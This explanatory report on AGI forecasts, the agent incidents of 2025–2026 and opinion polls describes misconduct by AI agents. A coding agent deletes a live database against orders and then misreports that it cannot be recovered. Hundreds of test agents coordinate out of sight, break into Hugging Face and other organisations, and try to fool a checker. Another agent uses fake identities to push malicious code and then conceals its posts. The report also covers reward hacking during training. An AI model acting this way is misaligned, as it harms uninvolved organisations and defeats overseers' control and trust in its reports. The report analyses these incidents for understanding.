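The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) notes that other outlets quote different earlier forecasts, so it is uncertain exactly how his forecast has changed.

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for it by training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports a version in which the AI has knowledge up to 1901 and must make Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Both versions are far stricter than LEAP's threshold, since a professional at the 90th percentile could not have discovered relativity. He still expects AGI about twenty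 years earlier than LEAP's median expert.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years. That means between January 2027 and January 2028, so it is too early to call his prediction wrong.

Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October 2025 that the company would have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, TechCrunch reported. That milestone is narrower than AGI, but people who expect AI to improve itself would consider it more important. Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 did not come true.

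An early date can help a company attract investors and staff, because both want to join before the industry's most important product exists. Hassabis is Alphabet's chief scientist and DeepMind's chairman, and he also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that raised $2.1 billion in 2026. According to Tom's Guide, he has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. Leaders who choose striking language for such reasons may still sincerely expect AGI soon.

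Investors have a similar interest. Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital published his yearly *State of AI Report* on 8 October 2026, with nine predictions for the next twelve months. The last was simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich did not define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone could judge the prediction in a year. Benaich did grade his ten predictions from the year before, counting two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

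People who warn about AI also moved their predicted dates forward in November. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very many people or a government would be overthrown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls that timeline an outlier even among people who fear such disasters, most of whom think in terms of a few years. The article also describes how small this community is. Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, and both reacted to the same METR report. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately.

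### What the sceptics answer

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, believes language models can't reach human-level intelligence, however large they get. He thinks AI needs to learn how the physical world behaves and can't learn this from text. If he is right, METR's trend is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because it measures progress in a kind of AI that won't get there. LeCun has founded a company to develop the alternative, so he too has a financial interest in his forecast.

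Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought agents still lacked several things an employee has, including the ability to keep learning on the job. Hassabis named much the same obstacles in April 2026: models don't update their knowledge from new experience, lose track of information in long tasks, and make elementary mistakes. They largely agree on what is missing, but Hassabis expects fixing it to take about three years and Karpathy about ten. Neither has published a calculation, and Karpathy gave his estimate before most of the progress described above.

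Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised language models for years, doubts claims that AGI is imminent. His reputation depends partly on those doubts, much as a company's valuation depends partly on optimism. Readers can use such motives to infer which way a forecast might be wrong, but not whether it is wrong. Judging that requires checking how each person's earlier forecasts turned out.

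### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Marcus publicly disputed that Astra was AGI.

Brockman's hint is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires an autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at 65% of the company's internal research tasks that take a person four to eight hours. Those tasks are harder than much ordinary office work, but the definition also covers work that needs judgement over weeks, and nobody has shown that Astra can do most of that work.

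Others in the industry still placed AGI in the future. Hassabis said in October that it was two to three years away, and Benaich predicted it for 2027. Hassabis, as a rival, has an obvious reason not to say that OpenAI reached AGI first, but Benaich has less reason, and his report favours very early dates.

About a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought that AGI already existed by the poll's looser definition. Someone who says Astra is AGI by that definition may still agree with Marcus about what the model can do.

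### Who has been right so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk* checks older forecasts from a tournament on threats to humanity, using 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not simply cautious about new technology.

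More recent forecasts have mostly been too slow as well:

| Forecast | Made by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 14% on hard LiveCodeBench Pro programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030 | LEAP's median expert, late 2025 | 33% shortly after the survey |
| An 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | LEAP's median expert, spring 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Benjamin Todd, 2025 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
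| Combined annualised revenue of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | LEAP's superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| A long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, around 2054 | AI Impacts' median researcher, December 2024 | OpenAI claimed a solution to one in September 2026 |

The programming result in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* is less dramatic than it looks. The test had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader commented on the post that four earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore solved four more than any one of those models, but only two more than all of them combined. The mathematics claim also calls for caution, because checking the proof could take years.

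The last three rows come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concludes that the public and the superforecasters underestimated AI the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to expect too much, though he thinks only slightly. By his account, someone who expected whatever the leaders promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have done "pretty well".

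Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and he sits on LEAP himself, so he had a stake in the forecasts he was judging. He does include his own failures, such as giving AI only a 7% chance of solving an important open problem by December 2027. He also says most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect on economic growth and employment by now.

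The unsigned AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher on the leaders. By September 2026 it had judged five prominent forecasts, and four had failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton's, that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Amodei's, that AI would write 90% of code in 2025
- Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Altman's, that agents would join the workforce in 2025

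The one success was that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which a Google DeepMind model did in 2025.

These two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. The Ledger scores forecasts only on whether they came true by the stated date, so one that comes true six months late fails as completely as one that never does, whereas Todd considers how late it was. The Ledger also includes only the five "loudest" forecasts, which are probably bolder than most and too few to give a reliable success rate. Musk's forecast was still badly wrong by either standard.

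Todd's rule gives a rough way to adjust the leaders' AGI dates. If what they promise takes one to three times as long as they say, Hassabis' two to three years become two to nine, and AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035. But Todd derived the rule from forecasts that looked about six months ahead, and nobody knows whether it holds for longer forecasts or for a milestone as broad as AGI.

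It is equally unclear how far to correct LEAP's AGI date of 2050. Its experts expected AI to score 33% on a programming test five years later than it did, but that error doesn't show how far off their AGI date is, if it is wrong at all. Test scores have repeatedly risen faster than forecasters expected, while economic effects have stayed about as small as they expected, and LEAP's definition of AGI requires good performance in real occupations. Still, the record suggests that LEAP's date is more likely to be too late than too early. The panel should provide better evidence over time, because the institute can identify the members who forecast these early questions well and see when they expect AGI.

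### The main forecasts compared

The table gives the most recent dates for each source, or a range or statement where the forecaster gave no median. The AI Impacts dates come from Portfolio, and Benaich's comes from Lee. Zvi adds that he would be surprised, but not shocked, if there were still nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher at the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown.

| Who | Event | Median year or nearest equivalent | Condition | Made |
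|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures team | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Nobody deliberately slows development much | November 2026 |
| Zvi | Superhuman AI researcher | After 2027, but not by much | None | November 2026 |
| Nathan Benaich | AGI, undefined | 2027 | None | October 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2027 to early 2028 | None | January 2025 |
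| Demis Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | None | October 2026 |
| Metaculus forecasters | First weakly general AI system | 2028 | None | July 2026 |
| Metaculus forecasters | First general AI system, including robotics | 2032 | None | July 2026 |
| Andrej Karpathy | AGI | About 2035 | None | October 2025 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | HLMI | 2042 | Science continues without major disruption | December 2024 |
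| LEAP superforecasters | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047 | It happens before 2100 | April to May 2026 |
| LEAP experts | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, or about 2057 without the condition | It happens before 2100 | April to May 2026 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | Full automation of labour | 2098 | None | December 2024 |

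## What AI agents did in the incidents of 2025 and 2026

None of the agents in the incidents of 2025 and 2026 was AGI by the stricter definitions, but some of them broke into real companies. The incidents are of three kinds, which news reports often group together as AI "going rogue". Sometimes a person uses an agent to do harm, and the agent does roughly what that person wants. Sometimes an agent makes a mistake while doing what its user asked. Sometimes an agent goes beyond what anyone authorised, referred to below as overreach. These problems need different remedies. For example, banning a criminal's account stops misuse but doesn't prevent an agent from deleting the wrong folder by mistake.

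### Lost data and an espionage campaign, 2025

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using Replit's coding agent, as an ordinary customer, to build an app. He wrote online at the time that he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that he couldn't get the data back. Lemkin soon noticed the loss and restored the data. Replit apologised and said it would keep test databases separate from live ones.

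The deletion was overreach, since Lemkin had forbidden changes, but an error seems to have triggered it. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" when the database appeared to be empty. That is weak evidence, because a language model asked to explain its behaviour will write something plausible whether or not it is true.

A Google coding agent's failure in the same month was more clearly a plain error. A user asked it to move some files into a new folder. It failed to create the folder, carried on as if the folder existed, and overwrote the files one after another.

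The espionage case was human misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state. By the time it noticed the campaign in mid-September, the attackers had got into a small number of their targets. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a handful of important decisions. The agent reported some passwords that didn't work, so its errors protected some of the targets. Outside security researchers complained that the report gave them little they could check.

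### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents that broke into it in July 2026 were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the test, and they were supposed to work separately and without internet access. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

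Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared internal system and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task. But they expected an automated checker to read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mostly hoping to find clues about how the checker worked.

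Hundreds of agents broke into a company to get past a checker that OpenAI wasn't using. They could have got full marks by handing in the text they already had.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one machine to having administrator access to parts of the company's systems. They also misused an account at a second organisation and an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Its staff had trouble investigating because commercial AI models couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers and refused to help, so the staff used a freely available Chinese model instead.

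Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and shut the agents out on 13 July. It reported the attack to the police and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

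OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop its agents. The agents had been leaving one another messages since May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about an earlier run of the same test, and the staff on call advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents crashed the internal system by overloading it. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted its tests on 7 July.

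The investigation by Wijk and colleagues found that many agents knew the attack was out of bounds. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined in. Earlier reports had suggested that the agents didn't understand what they were doing. Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

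A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it thought this would manipulate someone outside the test. But no agent alerted a human, and only three to six seem to have considered doing so.

These findings have limits. The investigators had six days on site. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and was allowed to remove non-public information from their report. They had far more material than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its work but weren't confident they would have caught any.

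### Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic identified them all on 24 July. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

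The models were again looking for hidden information on a simulated network. Anthropic had told them that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that helped to run the tests, they did have access. The three models responded differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What it did | How it responded to the signs |
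|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took a company's credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company's system was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials it had taken from a security company | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
| An unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

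Most of this resulted from mistakes, and people made the first one. A model that believes what its developer says about the test has a decent excuse for attacking what it finds there. Mythos 5 has less of an excuse, because it noted early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It decided that the internet wasn't real partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Opus 4.7 has the weakest excuse. It didn't stop in any of its four runs, and it reasoned in only two of them that the real company must be part of the exercise.

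### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident in the same month. It gave seven models a difficult hacking challenge on a simulated network, in 122 runs in total. The agents were allowed to attack only the simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions, across 10 of the runs, that broke this limit and targeted real people and organisations.

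In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the people who ran the project, created several fake identities and used them to press one of those people to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The reviewer refused the code. Agents also sent people malicious files and left hidden instructions for other AI systems. One agent posted an offer to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

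The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. It stopped every run within an hour. AISI has found no real-world harm, but says that several cases came close and that preventing harm depended on an alert person. A second outside tester reported more cases on the day AISI published its report, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

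### Why 8% is not the rate in ordinary use

Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 14%. That average combines very different models. AISI reports how many runs each of the two models had, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the rest follows by subtraction:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
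| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

These intervals understate the uncertainty because they assume that the runs were independent, but some agents picked up where others had left off. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to one long effort by a single agent.

Even a precise figure would apply only to this test. AISI had assigned the agents an attack, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, and provided internet access so that the agents could download tools. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat leaving the simulated network as necessary for success. None of these conditions would be present in an ordinary task such as tidying a spreadsheet.

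Anthropic's review found a far lower rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Neither rate describes ordinary use, and the two are hard to compare because Anthropic counted successful break-ins while AISI counted attempts. Anthropic's runs also presumably included many easier tasks and weaker models.

To work out a rate for ordinary use, one would need to know how many runs agents make and how many incidents go unnoticed:

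Reported incidents = number of runs × share of runs with an incident × share of incidents that somebody notices and reports

The rate of incidents per run is unknown, because no company publishes the number of runs and people may well notice only a small share of incidents. Anthropic found its six incidents only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. Suppose people report ten incidents in a month. If agents made 10 million runs and people reported every incident, the rate is one in a million runs. If people reported only 1% of the incidents, it is one in 10,000. If agents made a billion runs and people reported every incident, it is one in 100 million.

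The closest thing to a rate for everyday work comes from a simulation in OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra. The simulation used more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to the company's coding agent, but staff at an AI company may use agents quite differently from customers.

### Could a chat assistant have done the same?

In each case the agent could act without waiting for a person, but other features also mattered:

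| Incident | Kind | What mattered about the agent | What a chat assistant could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's deleted database | Overreach, probably after an error | It could change live data | Suggest the command, which Lemkin would have had to run |
| Google's overwritten files | Plain error | It didn't check that a step had worked | Suggest the same steps, but the user might have seen the first one fail |
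| Espionage campaign | Human misuse | It could do long jobs against many targets | Write code and give advice, with people doing the rest |
| Hugging Face | Overreach | It was persistent and could share discoveries with hundreds of others | Nothing comparable |
| Anthropic's tests | Error, then overreach by Opus 4.7 | It had internet access that nobody knew about | Describe an attack on a target it couldn't reach |
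| AISI's test | Overreach | It had internet access and kept trying new routes | Draft the deceptive messages, but not send them |

A chat assistant could have done the most harm in the espionage case, because the attackers wanted to break in and would have carried out its suggestions themselves, though they would have needed more staff and time. It could have done the least harm at Hugging Face, where no person wanted the attack and anyone carrying out the steps by hand would have had days to ask why a software test involved another company's servers.

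Working for longer also made overreach more likely. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. This is a problem for companies that sell agents, because customers want agents that keep trying when a job gets difficult.

### Faulty tests or a disposition of the models

Anthropic calls its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the people who set up the tests made mistakes and the models did more or less what the tests required. If that is true of the other incidents, better test environments would solve most of the problem. If the models instead tend to break limits whenever a task is hard enough, similar incidents could happen wherever somebody gives them access and a difficult goal.

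Much of the evidence does suggest that the tests led the agents to behave this way. Developers had removed the usual safeguards, told agents to attack things and in many cases given them tasks they couldn't complete. AISI's agents were not told how they could use the internet, as OpenAI points out, but their instructions did name some systems as off limits. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's repeat of the ExploitGym test after the Hugging Face attack, using the instructions and software that its customers get. In preliminary results, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell, in the largest drop by a factor of more than 100.

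Poor test design explains how agents reached real systems better than it explains what they did there. The agents at Hugging Face joined the attack after writing that it was out of bounds. Some of AISI's agents overreached even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, and nobody had told any of AISI's agents to deceive people.

The differences between models also suggest a disposition. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 overreached in a fifth of its runs and five other models never did. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance if the runs were independent, though some models may have had more of the runs with faulty instructions. Of the three Anthropic models, the newest stopped when it recognised a real target and the oldest did not, but they faced different situations, and Anthropic warns against concluding much from them.

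Evidence from training is more direct. OpenAI reviewed the training of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and found cases where the model had earned a reward by cheating or by breaking into parts of its environment that it wasn't supposed to use. Both behaviours became more common as training went on, which is about what one would expect, since training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The outside investigators did not examine training, so this evidence comes from OpenAI alone, but a company has little reason to invent a finding that makes its own methods look bad.

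OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises the launch announcement for leaving out less flattering results from independent testers. In the testers' simulations, Astra created fake identities to attack software projects outside its task, and it sometimes asked for permission, then went ahead without human approval.

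AISI measured this in September 2026. In simulations with Astra's hacking filters off, the model completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported. The difference suggests that Astra was more inclined to attack, though it could partly reflect greater skill. For example, the results would have been the same if both models had tried the attack in 30% of runs, with Astra nearly always succeeding and Sol succeeding about a fifth of the time. Either way, Astra tried in at least 29.2% of runs, so the new training had not removed the tendency under these conditions.

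Both explanations seem partly right. Some of these models tend to keep going past a limit when the permitted route is blocked, and the tests gave them unusual freedom to do so. Nothing suggests that the agents wanted to cause damage or had goals unrelated to their tasks. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is reassuring for its customers, but it also means that good behaviour depended heavily on the instructions and software around the model. Someone who runs a capable model without them can't count on the same result.

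### Pauses and a shelved release

Developers responded by pausing some of their training and testing. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, and in August it said it had also halted part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also lists organisational changes at the company. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training, and OpenAI paused all other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not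 reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was probably a bigger sacrifice for OpenAI than the short pauses, since it gave up the planned launch of a finished product. The pauses don't seem to have slowed Anthropic much, judging by METR's estimate that its pace had roughly doubled.

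## Public opinion after the agent incidents of 2026

In late September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they were concerned AI could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac linked its poll to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", but on the few questions that pollsters had also asked before the summer's break-ins, people's answers changed much less than the headlines suggest.

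### Five American polls in four weeks

In a Politico poll carried out by Public First, 17% of respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk that it would, and 26% saw a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, though one person may use "moderate" for a 5% chance and another for 40%.

The 73% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is made up of 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone can easily be somewhat concerned about a potential threat that they think will never happen.

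Most Americans worried that AI would act by itself to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use it to harm others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

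All five pollsters also asked about the pace of development:

| Poll | Interviews | Sample | Answers about the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Slow down; very few want to stop completely |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 adults | 55% call a slowdown good, 13% bad |
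| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC | Results out by 8 October | US adults | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Quinnipiac's dates and sample size come from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

Support for slower development was 48%, 55% or 77%, depending on the poll. The answer choices probably explain much of the difference. In Politico's poll, people who wanted companies to go slower without stopping had to choose between a pause and carrying on, or say they didn't know. Quinnipiac included going slower without stopping as one of four options, and it was the most popular. Reuters/Ipsos asked whether a slowdown would be good or bad, and almost a third of respondents were not sure or didn't answer. In all three polls, though, people who wanted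 AI to slow down clearly outnumbered those who didn't.

### The same questions before and after

Quinnipiac has the most useful comparison because it asked the same question before and after the incidents. In March 2026, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In late September, 53% said so.

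The large rise therefore came before agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and no similar rise followed. If the March sample was about as big as September's, the change between the two polls has a margin of error of about five points. A rise of up to three points could have gone unnoticed, but another 11-point rise would almost certainly have shown up.

But the question could miss a rise in fear of catastrophe, because few people expect a rogue agent to affect their own daily life. Someone who became more afraid in July could give Quinnipiac the same answer in September as in March.

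Reuters/Ipsos did find a rise. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society went from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question began in March. To see how much of a change chance could produce, suppose that both polls had random samples of 1,277 people. The margin of error for the difference is then

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) = 0.038,

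or 3.8 points. Starting from the published margin of three points for a single poll gives 4.2. Either way, the three-point rise is smaller than the margin. The true change could be anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven. Each poll would have needed roughly 2,000 people for a three-point rise to stand out from chance, and even then only just.

The comparison has another problem that a bigger sample would not have solved. Both polls came after OpenAI had linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack in July. If opinion did shift between August and September, a later event is a more likely cause than the first reports of the break-in.

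Over a longer period, YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. The 2023 figure comes from YouGov (2023), the 2024 figure from MarketingProfs, and the other two from YouGov's spring 2025 and spring 2026 polls.

| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
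| March 2025 | 37% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

Fear of extinction was thus nearly as common in late 2023 as in spring 2026, with a dip in between. Gallup (2026) found a similar pattern with a different question. The share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. A pollster who compared autumn 2026 only with 2025 would therefore find a striking rise, but part of it would be a return to 2023 levels.

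All these polls used a new sample each time. Interviewing the same people again gives a more precise comparison because it removes chance differences between samples. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed about 1,300 Americans this way, most of them in February and March and again between 16 June and 19 July. The second round ended the day before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, so it makes a good baseline. A third round would show how many people changed their minds afterwards, and in which direction.

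### How much worry came before the summer

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that in December 2025, eight in ten registered voters already preferred a careful approach to AI over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. When Reuters/Ipsos offered a similar choice in September 2026, 73% preferred safe and responsible development. The two polls differ too much to show that support for caution fell, and they don't show that it began with the incidents.

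Fear that AI would escape human control was also common before July. Fox News polled 1,004 registered voters from 28 February to 2 March 2026, and 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. The 21-point difference between this figure and Quinnipiac's 73% does not measure a rise in concern, because the Fox poll had no "somewhat concerned" option and people with mild worries had to choose between "very" and "not very". If only the stronger answers are counted, Fox's 52% is higher than Quinnipiac's 38%.

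The figures for "too fast" are just as hard to compare. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives results for February. YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,549 adult citizens about the pace of AI for *The Economist* from 9 to 11 May.

| Pollster | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
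| YouGov, May 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% | – |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

The table supports only one modest conclusion, that a clear majority thought AI was moving too fast well before any agent broke into Hugging Face. The changes between polls are not meaningful. Opinion rose by a point if measured from February, but fell by seven if measured from May. If we exclude the people who told Pew they weren't sure, 75% of the rest said "too quickly", and October looks like a fall of 11 points. YouGov (2026) asked a similar question at the end of May and found that only 22% thought the pace was about right, five points fewer than three weeks before.

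Headlines about new survey results can also mislead, because the interviews may be older than the headlines suggest. AI entered the top ten of Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears for the first time in 2026, but the interviews were too early to reflect the incidents. They took place from 7 to 21 April, as Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* mentions at the end. Chapman had also never asked specifically about AI before, so AI could not have made the list in earlier years. In the survey, 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process and 49.7% that it would harm the economy, fears that have little to do with agents breaking into servers.

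Worry about AI was widespread, but few voters considered it a top issue. The Argument (2026) polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June and found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Just 2% did both. The pollster Lakshya Jain explains the gap by saying that the danger stays theoretical as long as voters don't see AI's effects in their own lives. Very few voters have ever used Hugging Face, so this may also be why the incidents moved opinion so little.

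### What else happened in September

The autumn polls were taken two months after the break-in, amid a lot of other news. Early in September a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another scientist at the company, put the chance of this at more than 10% within a decade. Other current and former employees gave similar warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Politico's interviews began the next day. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll a week later, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown.

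These warnings may have affected people more than the incidents did, because hearing the people who build the software say that it might kill everyone is more alarming than reading that it has hacked a website. The polls cannot separate the two effects, partly because the warnings were about the same dangers that the incidents had exposed.

The timing was similar in Britain. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presents the September results as a response to "a series of warnings" that week. But the British public had also heard about the incidents, so the timing doesn't show that the warnings were the cause.

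Party politics also seems to have played a part. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. Among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Both groups could read about the same incidents, so the incidents alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried. People may partly have followed the politicians they trust. President Trump had opposed a slowdown, while the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence.

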